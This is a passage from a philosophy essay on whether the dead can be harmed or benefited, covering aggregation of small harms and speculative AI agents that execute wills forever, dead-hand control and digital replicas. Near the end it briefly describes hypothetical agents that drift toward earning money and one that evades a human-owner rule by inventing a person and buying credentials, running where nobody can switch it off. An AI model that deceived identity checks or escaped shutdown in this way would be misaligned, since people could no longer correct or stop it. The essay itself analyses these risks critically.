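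Small benefits add up in the same way. Suppose there is no cult, and Rosa leaves an agent that says one kind thing about her every day to a willing listener. If each remark is worth 0.01, then after 274 years the agent will have done her as much good as the whole century she lived. That is about as hard to believe as the harm done by the cult.

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, uses real people to make a similar argument. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson badly wanted people to appreciate their work, and hardly anyone did until they were dead. Bramble argues that if posthumous success could benefit them, their enormous fame should mean that their lives weren't so unfortunate after all, but their lives still seem unfortunate. One could reply that posthumous benefits are real but always slight, though Bramble can't think of a principled reason why they would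 be. Rosa's case is harder to answer with that reply, because each harm in it is already slight.

### When Rosa's life goes bad

On the time-of-desire view, which Pitcher's defenders tend to accept, the cult harms Rosa while she is alive. Suppose she formed her wish at sixty and the cult lasts for 274 years. The loss of 1,000 units then falls on her last forty years, at 25 units a year, while the rest of her life brought her only about 10 units a year. So she was badly off at her seventieth birthday party, however much she enjoyed it. Someone might object that she then never had an excellent life for the cult to spoil. Kultgen replies that the view changes only the time at which her life goes bad. The view still implies that someone could ruin a wonderful life just by forming a weak wish, which is no easier to accept.

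Kultgen also asks what it would be reasonable to fear. Will has had a wonderful life and has a couple of hours left. It would be strange for him to worry that a great many small harms after his death might mean his life hadn't been worth living. That seems right, but Will could reasonably fear that the business he spent his life building will collapse next month. The first fear seems strange because it treats trifles as adding up to a catastrophe, not because the harms would come after his death.

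In a second test, Rosa learns about the cult at thirty, and Kultgen says it would be absurd for her to end her life to avoid it. This test is less useful because, if she already has the wish, dying sooner wouldn't get rid of it. She would do better to stop caring what people say about her, which would remove the harm on Asker's principle that abandoned wishes no longer count.

### Limits on the sum

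Someone who believes in posthumous harm can try to change the way it adds up. With the same made-up figures, Rosa's life would have these values under different rules:

| Rule | Cult, after 274 years | Cult, after 1,000 years | Agent, after 274 years | Agent, after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day counts in full | 0 | −2,650 | 2,000 | 4,650 |
| The wish counts once | 999.99 | 999.99 | 1,000.01 | 1,000.01 |
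| All posthumous effects together count for at most 50 | 950 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| The weight halves every 50 years after death | 743 | 737 | 1,257 | 1,263 |
| Nothing after death counts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Counting a wish once is too crude a rule, although it fits the wording of Rosa's. She wanted people to say *only* good things about her, and the first insult made that impossible. Kultgen shows the problem with a pair of living victims. For five years, Michael and Dwight both want their partners to be faithful. Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's is unfaithful fifty times in a long affair. Neither man ever finds out or feels any effect. If unfelt harm is possible at all, Dwight has surely suffered more of it, but a rule that counts each man's wish once treats them as equally harmed. The rule would also mean that an agent that missed one of the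 grandson's birthdays had no reason, for the dead woman's sake, to remember the next.

A defender could say that Dwight's single wish was frustrated to a greater degree. Kultgen answers that the cult must then be frustrating Rosa's wish to an ever greater degree. But this assumes that the degree can rise forever. A wish can't be more than completely frustrated, and when nobody has spoken well of Rosa for a century, hers must be close to that point.

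That is a reason to cap the total. Kultgen objects that any cap is arbitrary. With a cap of 50 units, the cult's first 5,000 days of abuse harm Rosa and the next day's abuse does not, though the words, the wish and its strength are the same. The sudden stop disappears if each day's abuse counts for 0.02 per cent less than the previous day's, because the total then approaches 50 without ever reaching it. But then nobody can tell how bad an insult is without knowing how many came before it, which Kultgen finds just as strange.

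To argue that repetition makes no difference, Kultgen describes a travelling salesperson who moves to a new region every three months for thirty years. An enemy follows and spreads the same slander in each place, and the salesperson never learns of it. The last slander does seem as bad as the first. But there are only about 120 slanders, so under the gradual decline just described, the last would still count for almost 98 per cent as much as the first, a difference too small for anyone to detect by intuition. Each slander also damages the salesperson's reputation among new people, whereas Rosa's cult repeats itself to members who already believe the worst. If Rosa had wanted a good reputation, as most people do, most of the damage would have been done once the members believed the worst about her.

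The size of the cap could depend on what the person wanted. Kultgen reports that Boonin measures felt and unfelt harms by how much the person would prefer to avoid them. Kultgen thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because even weak preferences about each insult add up. But we could instead consider Rosa's preference about the whole series. If she would have given up at most one good week of her life to silence the cult forever, then all its abuse together harms her by about 0.2 units.

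This seems the least arbitrary way to set a cap, though it relies on people's ability to imagine a hundred thousand insults, and it gives fanatics very high caps. In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre mentions Herostratos, who burned down the temple of Diana at Ephesus solely to get into the history books, and was executed for it. If he knew he would be executed and was willing to die for fame, historians may have been doing him a great deal of good ever since by writing about him.

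### Whether time since death matters

Letting the weight of posthumous events fade is somewhat intuitive, since few people feel that insulting Cleopatra is as serious as insulting someone who died last year. But the weight has to fade fairly fast. If it halves every 200 years instead of every 50, the cult still cancels the value of Rosa's life after about 860 years.

Scarre argues that the consideration owed to the dead doesn't fade. If slandering the dead harms the person as she was when alive, then Cleopatra and Diana, Princess of Wales, can both be victims, and it doesn't matter how long ago either died. On this view, feeling closer to Diana is no better a reason to give her more weight than living nearer to someone would be. Caring less about past harms, as Parfit's patient does, wouldn't favour Diana either, since on Pitcher's account both harms are in the past.

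Scarre allows one exception, which is that the claims of people who care less about the distant future may weaken with time. In *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, he suggests that if Troy had fallen a hundred years after Priam's death, it would have been less bad for Priam, or not bad at all, because he probably cared less about what happened so far ahead. A poet who longs for immortal fame might care more about having readers in two thousand years than in two hundred. So any discount for time should depend on what the person cared about.

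This is more convincing than a fixed rate. Scarre doubts that Richard III, who died in 1485, cared what people in the twenty-first century would think of him, so his modern critics probably do him little harm. But the exception doesn't apply to Rosa, who wanted people to speak well of her however long she had been dead. Scarre's equality is still compatible with a cap, because Cleopatra and Diana could have equally strong claims even if there were a limit to the total harm that insults could do to either of them.

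### Whether a life is a sum

Another response is to deny that the value of a life is a total. Frugé contrasts the view that well-being over time is just the sum of well-being at each moment with views on which the shape of a life also matters. If shape matters, a life that improves may be better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of good. But if shape is only one more thing to add, the cult's abuse can outweigh it too. To avoid that result for Rosa, one has to say that the abuse adds nothing to the total, perhaps because her life already has its shape and the cult plays no part in it. It is then unclear why the collapse of a founder's institution a month after his death should count.

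Parfit defended a more limited claim of this kind. He compared a century of ecstasy with an eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes, and held that no amount of muzak and potatoes could be as good for him as the century of ecstasy. Likewise, perhaps no number of insults after Rosa's death could outweigh the good in her life. Kultgen replies that on such a view three seconds of ecstasy would be better than twenty drab but decent years, and the slightest harm during life would be worse than any amount of posthumous harm. For example, the bother of signing some paperwork would be worse for a woman than having her will ignored after her death.

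This reply argues against a stronger claim than Parfit's. He said only that muzak and potatoes could never match a century of ecstasy, so they might still match three seconds of it. But if they can match three seconds and never a century, their total value must have a limit, which brings back the cap.

If posthumous harm can't be measured on the same scale as the good in Rosa's life, the cult would never cancel her 1,000 units. Kultgen points out that the harm would still accumulate on its own scale. An agent that had to choose between helping a living person and helping a dead one would also have no way to compare the two.

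In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle concludes that if anything good or bad reaches the dead, it is "weak and almost negligible", or at least not enough to make happy people unhappy or unhappy people happy. Earlier in Book 1, *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, he offers a reason why these effects might be slight. He says that small pieces of luck don't change how well a life goes, though many great ones can make it better or spoil it. He thinks a happy life consists mainly of virtuous activity, with luck as a necessary addition, and nobody can take that activity away from Rosa after she has died.

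A small cap alone wouldn't guarantee Aristotle's result. Suppose a life counts as happy if it is worth more than 800 units. A posthumous loss of only 5 units would then turn a happy life worth 803 into an unhappy one. Aristotle's claim is safer if happiness depends on what a person did rather than on a total. This gives Bramble the principled reason he couldn't find, but only if one accepts Aristotle's account of happiness, which a desire theorist won't. It also implies, contrary to Feinberg, that the founder would hardly be affected if his institution collapsed a month after his death.

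### Giving up posthumous harm

Kultgen rejects all these limits and concludes that nothing after death can harm anyone. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid because it follows from several claims that seem obviously true, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Kultgen says we can avoid Posthumous Repugnancy just by giving up the idea of posthumous harm, which was already controversial.

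But giving it up may not be enough. Suppose Rosa also wanted people to speak well of her while she was alive. A hundred thousand people in a distant stadium each say one unkind thing about her, and she never hears about it or feels any effect. If each remark harms her by 0.01 units, the remarks together harm her by 1,000. This is as hard to believe as the harm done by the cult, and Rosa is alive when it happens. The existence requirement rules out the harm from the cult but not the harm from the stadium. The experience requirement rules out both, but it also implies that Nagel's betrayed man has lost nothing.

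Anyone who thinks the betrayed man has lost something therefore needs a limit on how small, unfelt harms and benefits add up among the living, and the same limit could apply to the dead. Frugé's example of Aggie's failing business suggests that this limit would also be less arbitrary than one that began at death. So Kultgen's argument seems to be a better objection to unlimited addition than to posthumous harm. Defenders of posthumous harm must still say what the limit is, and every candidate has awkward results.

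### Why this matters for an agent that never stops

Real cults and families eventually lose interest in the dead, so the total rarely grows large. An agent that keeps fulfilling a standing wish could make it much larger. Suppose the money that keeps Rosa's agent running could instead save a child who has 1,000 units of good life ahead. If every kind remark counts in full and the agent would otherwise run for 300 years, spending the money on praise for Rosa would do more good than saving the child.

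Rosa wouldn't be the only one with a claim. Chan asks whether the living can really have obligations to billions of people who no longer exist. If just a million of them had agents like Rosa's, together they would gain 3.65 million units a year, equal to the value of 3,650 excellent lives, even if none of them had wanted anything important. The number of dead people also keeps growing, so without some limit, their claims could eventually outweigh those of the living by number alone.

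A cap on what each person can gain doesn't entirely prevent this. With a cap of 50 units, a million dead people could still gain 50 million. But each would reach the cap in less than fourteen years, and the agent could then do them no more good. If the weight halves every 50 years instead, a kind word about Rosa 500 years after her death does her about a thousandth as much good as one on the day she died. Either rule protects the living by making the agent's later work worth little or nothing to the person it was set up to serve.

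## An AI agent built to carry out a will indefinitely

Rosa's agent is imaginary, but Hu and Long have designed one much like it. Their Afterlife Delegation Protocol, published in August 2026, describes an AI agent that starts work when a person dies and carries out that person's will indefinitely. The project is speculative design, which means they simulated a possible future to see how people would behave in it. Visitors to their website can draft a will and watch a simulated agent carry it out, but they can't activate it, and Hu and Long haven't built an agent for anyone who has died.

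### How the agent would work

An AI interviewer first questions the person at length about what the agent may say, do and spend, what it must refuse, and what could end it. Hu and Long expect people to give platitudes when asked broadly what should outlive them, so the interviewer asks about details, such as what the agent may spend in its fortieth year. It also returns to contradictions, such as forbidding the agent to have money but giving it duties that cost money. Over several weeks the person can revise the will and rehearse it. In a rehearsal, the person talks to the agent as if already dead, or watches it deal with a grieving relative or an impostor, and then rewrites any clause that worked badly.

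The agent must not start until the person has died. Software can't observe a death, so anyone may put down a deposit and file a claim that the person is dead. Official registries, witnesses the person chose and the length of the person's silence all count as evidence. Others then have time to challenge the claim, though less when the evidence is strong, and any authenticated sign of life from the person defeats it. Hu and Long admit that money payable on a death in effect rewards killing the person.

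Once the claim stands, the agent receives the money and nobody can change the will. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain, so no single company, relative or court can change its instructions. It spends no more than its endowment earns, and anyone may add to the endowment. Newer AI models can replace the one that runs it, but they must still follow the original will. People can shut the agent down only by a method the dead person accepted in the will, such as a joint decision by descendants, a court's confirmation or a community vote.

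### What people wanted it to do

Hu and Long are still collecting wills, and are recruiting people of different faiths and of none. They report four early, qualitative observations and illustrate them with quotations from participants. The observations show what some people ask for but don't establish how common those requests are.

After a long interview, one participant wanted the agent only to look after their social media photographs forever, retouching old and new pictures so that the feed always looked current and flattering. "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive," the participant explained.

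Another participant, from a Chinese family that venerates its ancestors, wanted the agent to greet the grandchildren and bless them for the year ahead every Qingming, the spring festival when families tend graves. The grandchildren could send the agent cryptocurrency instead of burning the traditional paper money, and it would spend this on its own upkeep.

Some Buddhist participants wanted their agents to go on giving to others and reciting scripture, so that the merit would benefit them in later lives. A Christian participant who regretted a past wrong asked whether an agent could keep atoning for it by paying people back.

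Some of these wishes may not be the kind that could benefit a dead person. Hu and Long present the website to visitors as a service, and they compare the interview to a salesperson drawing requirements out of a client who doesn't yet know what they want. Someone may therefore form a wish for the first time while answering a question about the agent's fortieth year. On Asker's principle, a wish is a safer basis for posthumous benefit if it was long-standing and stable. The participant with the photographs already took trouble over them, so that wish is probably a safer basis than one that first came up during an interview. Revising the will over several weeks also helps, because it gives people time to abandon ideas they don't really care about.

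The table gives the verdicts on the four requests, assuming there is no afterlife. The last column covers what anyone owes, not whether the dead person gains.

| Request | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists | Duty-based views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep photographs flattering | No benefit | Some benefit, if the wish was stable | Doubtful, since the pictures would be partly false | Anyone who promised has a reason to do it, within the limits of honesty |
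| Bless the grandchildren every year | No benefit to the dead person, though the grandchildren may enjoy it | A benefit if the person wanted the grandchildren to feel blessed and they do | Perhaps, if a lasting family bond is on the list | Anyone who promised has a reason to do it, but the grandchildren may decline |
| Do good works for later lives | No benefit | The wish for a better next life fails, but a separate wish to help people can succeed | Perhaps, if the gifts add to what the person achieved | Anyone who promised has a reason to do it, and the recipients gain in any case |
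| Atone for a past wrong | No benefit | A benefit if the person wanted the victims to get their money back, but not if the person wanted only a better judgment | Perhaps, if making amends is on the list | A strong case for repayment, which the estate owes to the victims |

The request about the photographs resembles Feinberg's wish for a good name. The main difference is that Feinberg minded the libels because they were false, whereas this participant wants to leave an impression that is partly false. A desire theorist can say this doesn't matter if the participant only wanted to look good. Kauppinen's account also requires a worthwhile aim, and hiding every bad photograph for several centuries may not be one.

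A grandparent may want to give the blessings personally, just as Feinberg wanted to write his book himself, and an agent can't arrange that. It can only deliver a blessing that the grandparent composed, or compose a new one on the grandparent's instructions.

The participant was pleased that with cryptocurrency, unlike burned paper, "for the first time the ancestor can actually spend it". But the agent does the spending, so the money helps the ancestor only if the ancestor gains from the further blessings it pays for. Hu and Long point out that the agent's survival would depend on how faithfully the living keep paying. This may put pressure on the grandchildren, and a grandson who is short of money one spring might feel that he is letting his grandmother die a second time.

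### If there is an afterlife

People who venerate their ancestors often believe that the ancestors still exist, but the grandchildren can receive a greeting whether or not that is true. The Buddhist and Christian requests depend much more on what happens after death. If people still have experiences after they die, hedonism no longer rules out a benefit to them, and the verdicts in the last two rows of the table have to change.

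If there is rebirth, and the merit of the agent's gifts makes the donor's next life happier, a hedonist can say that the agent benefits the donor. This assumes that the child born into that life is the donor, even though the child won't remember signing a will. If the child is someone else, the agent has done something more like leaving an inheritance to a stranger. Theories of well-being can't settle whether the child is the donor, or whether gifts from a machine earn merit at all, though Hu and Long note that making merit on behalf of the dead is an established Buddhist practice.

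The request may also be self-defeating. Hu and Long observe that Buddhist teaching trains people to let go, which an agent acting in someone's name forever would put off indefinitely. A person who wants both merit and release from attachment may not get both from such an agent. The agent could serve both wishes better by giving all the money away in its first year and then stopping.

The Christian participant asked about the agent's good deeds, "does that still count as me?" According to Hu and Long, under Christian doctrine it doesn't, because judgment is final at death, although belief in purgatory and prayers for the dead leaves some room for doubt. If judgment is final, the agent can't improve the participant's fate after death, however much it gives away. But if the deeds of others can shorten a soul's suffering, even a hedonist should count the agent's work as a benefit to the participant.

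But atonement seems to require more than repayment. It normally involves remorse, and the agent's payments in the year 2200 would express only the remorse the participant felt when signing the will. That remorse and the decision to set money aside belong to the participant's own life and are complete before the agent does anything. The later payments could make the decision successful, as later events can make a life's work successful, but they couldn't add to the participant's remorse. Finding the people concerned and paying them back now would also be better than leaving the task to any agent.

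### What changes when the executor is an AI

Hu and Long point out that every earlier arrangement for acting after death relied on trusting living people. Their software agent would take the place of a relative, lawyer or friend.

On Partridge's view, the living have a reason to honour wills because they will leave wills of their own. The agent need not die and has no will to leave, so it has no such reason. The people who keep the blockchain running are mortal, and Hu and Long stress that each generation would have to choose to maintain it. But they could do so solely for their own transactions, without considering the dead.

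The agent may also have had no bond with the person it acts for. Dorsey (2022), in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, argues that we have reason to honour dead people's wishes because of our friendship with them, not because of their well-being. Friends have reason to help with each other's aims even when this doesn't benefit the friend, as when someone helps a friend deliver a present to her mother. Dorsey appeals to a similar relation between citizens and their political institutions to explain why the law respects the wishes of strangers. A program that interviewed someone for a few weeks is neither a friend nor a fellow citizen, so on this view it is hard to see what reason it could have to honour that person's wishes.

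Neither difference seems to matter much to whether the dead person benefits. An agent that cares nothing for the woman with the bird catalogue can finish it for her as well as a devoted daughter could. The executor's motives matter only when they are part of what the person wanted. For example, someone who hoped that people would remember her gets nothing from a program that posts her name every morning for other programs to read.

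The differences matter more on duty-based views. Jimmy keeps faith with his mother by keeping her laundromat open. Hu and Long describe the will in their design as "entrusted to no one". If so, nobody has made a promise that the agent's work could fulfill. If the agent breaks down in its thirtieth year, the dead person may have lost something, but it is hard to say who has wronged them. Someone who deliberately sabotaged the agent might wrong them, but a programmer who had never heard of them and made an honest mistake would not.

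An AI agent can also carry out far more instructions than any human executor would accept, such as retouching photographs every week for a century. It can therefore fulfil wishes that people previously had to give up. Most of these wishes are small, though, and there must be some limit to how much small benefits can add up to.

### Orders that go out of date

No executor, human or AI, can ask a dead person what they meant. But a human executor usually finishes within a few years, while the people involved are mostly the same. An agent that runs for centuries will face questions that its principal never imagined.

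A real case shows how quickly this can happen. Zhang Xuefeng, who advised Chinese families on choosing universities, died in March 2026. Independent developers soon released AI versions of him based on his public books, interviews and speeches. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 115 social media posts about these versions and their comments. One commenter expected the advice to be obsolete in a year or two, because admissions rules and the job market keep changing. A developer proposed keeping one version current by collecting other people's views and rewriting them in Zhang's style. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, living people would then decide what Zhang appears to recommend.

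These were unofficial versions, so the developers had no will to follow, but a will would not have removed the problem. One user in the study thought that the answers varied partly with the underlying AI model. Hu and Long would let newer models take over the agent while the will stays the same, and two models might interpret the same sentence differently. Whoever makes the models would then have some influence over what the dead person's instructions mean, even though nobody could change their wording.

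The agent would therefore still need judgment to interpret its orders, but it would have no discretion to refuse them. Brod saved Kafka's novels by disobeying his instruction to burn them, and Hu and Long acknowledge that "a faithful agent would have lit the fire".

If Brod's disobedience was good for Kafka, an agent that followed Kafka's instructions would have deprived him of that good. On a desire theory, too, refusing an instruction can be good for the person who gave it, when following it would defeat the wish behind it. For example, an executor who stops the birthday messages once they upset the grandson may serve the woman's interests better than an agent that keeps sending them.

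Whether an obedient agent serves the dead better than a human executor depends on how often their orders become harmful to their interests, and how harmful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone leaves ten orders. Eight would still benefit that person by 5 each, but circumstances have changed and the other two would now do 20 each in harm. A perfectly obedient agent carries out all ten, for a net benefit of 40 − 40 = 0. A human executor who neglects two of the good orders but refuses both bad ones produces 30. If the bad orders would do only 2 each in harm, the agent produces 36, which is more than the human's 30.

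Orders are more likely to go wrong as time passes, so discretion probably becomes more valuable the longer an agent runs. The rehearsals can help with problems the person thinks to test, such as a relative who asks the agent to stop, but not with ones nobody can foresee.

The agent itself can go wrong, as well as its orders. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), another work of speculative design, imagines agents that earn the money they run on after their owners die. With nobody left to notice or correct changes in their behaviour, they may drift toward whatever brings in money, until they no longer pursue the owner's objective. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, like domestic animals that have gone wild. The idea has some basis in a real project, Spore.fun, which since 2024 has run agents that hold their own money, issue cryptocurrency tokens to cover their costs and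 create successors, whose behaviour has diverged.

Hu and Long give their agent a will it can't alter and an endowment, which should reduce the pressure to earn money. They still list drift in the underlying models as an open problem. If the woman's agent gradually turned her bird catalogue into a page of advertisements for binoculars, it would no longer be fulfilling her wish.

So replacing a human executor with an AI mostly affects how cheaply and reliably someone can carry out a dead person's wishes. It can make a benefit to the dead more likely or longer lasting, but it doesn't help show that the dead can benefit at all. A hedonist who thinks Jimmy can do nothing for his mother has no reason to think a machine could. A desire theorist who thinks the finished catalogue benefits the woman would say the same if the neighbour had finished it by hand.

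### Power over the living

Even if such agents benefit the dead, there may be good reasons not to allow them. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a country where people can leave a "perpetual vote" in their wills, so that the government counts their choice of party in every future election. The dead would dilute the votes of the living, who alone have to live under the elected government, and could never learn anything that might change their minds. Hardly anyone would accept this, and Lam argues that we should be just as unwilling to let the dead control wealth.

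The law already gives the dead a good deal of control. People can leave money to their grandchildren on condition that they marry within a religion. Courts have also made a struggling college keep the name a dead donor required, although changing it would have brought in $20 million. English judges long ago limited how far into the future such control could extend, in practice to about a hundred years. But Delaware repealed its version of the limit for everything except real estate in 1995, and other American states followed in order to attract rich people's trusts. Lam imagines an extreme case in which every owner refuses to give anything up at death, so the living can only guard property that belongs to the dead.

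AI agents could make this worse. *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (Catanzaro, 2024) warns that they could give the dead lasting power over the living, and urges a return to stricter limits. Hu and Long concede that their own design would bring back a problem the law spent centuries containing. Their agent spends only what its endowment earns, so the endowment need never run out. If a million people each left $100,000 to such an agent, $100 billion would be permanently outside any living person's control.

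The law may do little to prevent such an agent. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, notes that a trust traditionally needed identifiable beneficiaries, but the law now permits trusts for animals and frozen human remains, and most likely for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions. Crawford argues that the old rule existed mainly so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. An agent that owns its money and serves only a dead person has nobody with such a claim to monitor it.

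This is a serious objection to building such agents, but it doesn't show that the dead gain nothing from them. The perpetual vote would be unjust even if every dead voter benefited each time their party won. Living citizens could also benefit from a second vote, but that doesn't entitle them to one. A dead person's interests can be outweighed by other claims. Lam also denies that the dead can be harmed, but the argument about voting doesn't depend on that. Dorsey thinks there are reasons to honour dead people's wishes, but agrees with Lam that these reasons don't amount to rights that almost always prevail.

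The strength of the competing claims depends on what the agent does. An agent that adds redstarts to a catalogue on a small budget has little power over anybody, while one that pays descendants to stay in a religion has a lot of power over them. The case for stopping the second agent is much stronger, even if the ancestor cared more about religion than the woman cared about birds.

But if the dead person's good is only one claim among others, somebody has to be able to weigh the claims and act on the result. In Hu and Long's design, the dead person decides in advance who may stop the agent and how. Someone who wanted to control their descendants could choose a method that they would find almost impossible to use. The reply to the objection therefore supports a different design, in which a court or some other living authority can always overrule the will. The agent would then carry out the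 will less reliably, but that seems an acceptable loss.

Legal limits on such an agent might be hard to enforce. Hu and Fangting imagine a rule that every such agent must have a human owner and a human heir, and an agent that complies by inventing a human. It buys credentials and hires people to pass the identity checks, and so inherits itself. Even if a court overruled the will, it could do little to stop an agent running on a network that nobody can switch off.

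### Whether a copy could be the dead person

Some of Hu and Long's Christian participants told their agents to speak about them but never as them. Other people may want an agent that talks in their voice and shares their memories. If such an agent were the dead person, that person would still exist, so the existence requirement would no longer rule out benefiting them.

Imitating someone is not enough to make an agent that person. In the rehearsals, people talk to their own agents while they are still alive. The agent is plainly not the person then, and nothing in it would have to change if the person died an hour later. Someone could also run two copies at once, which could send the grandson different birthday messages, and they couldn't both be his grandmother.

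Some philosophers think that a copy might still carry on part of a person. They start from Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, beliefs, desires and character, which comes in degrees. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) apply this view to language models trained on what a person has written and said. They assume that these models have no experiences and take no position on whether such a model literally extends the person. But they argue that it could achieve some of what people want longer lives for. For example, it could fulfil a wish to leave a finished novel, but not a wish to see Halley's Comet in old age, because that requires an experience.

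Iglesias and colleagues give the example of a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written four-fifths of her last book. She trains a model on all her work, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after she dies. If she would have approved of the ending it produces, they think it fair to say that she finished the novel through the model. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the model being even partly her. Her pages and outline shaped the ending, so on an account like Kauppinen's, her efforts contributed to the book. An agent that builds on the woman's bird notebooks does much the same for her without imitating her.

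Karpus and Strasser (2025) go further in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*. They argue that if psychological continuity doesn't require consciousness, a replica with no experiences could extend a "sliver" of a person, a little of what made that person who they were but not enough to count as survival. If continuity does require consciousness, the replica could still pass some of the person's beliefs on to living people, as a book can.

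A sliver of a dead person probably can't receive benefits on that person's behalf. Karpus and Strasser suggest that people who study Parfit's book and take on his outlook may carry a sliver of Parfit. Yet buying one of those readers lunch does nothing for Parfit. If a sliver in a conscious reader isn't enough to make the lunch good for Parfit, a sliver in a machine that feels nothing is unlikely to let a dead person benefit either.

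A copy can also expose the person it copies to harm. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, argues that if people's wishes about how others remember them affect their well-being, then misuse of a copy could go on harming them for as long as the copy exists. A company might have the copy advertise products to the person's family, or support causes that the person hated. Keeping the copy offline would not fully prevent this, because someone could ask it enough questions to train another copy on its answers. Zohny calls the possible harm unbounded, which, as with Rosa's cult, assumes that small harms add up without limit. Even a bounded harm could be a good reason not to leave a copy behind.

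The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to let researchers build a replica of him from his writings on condition that it would not outlive him. Karpus and Strasser report that the researchers deleted it after he died. If he wanted it deleted, the deletion may have done him some good on a desire theory.
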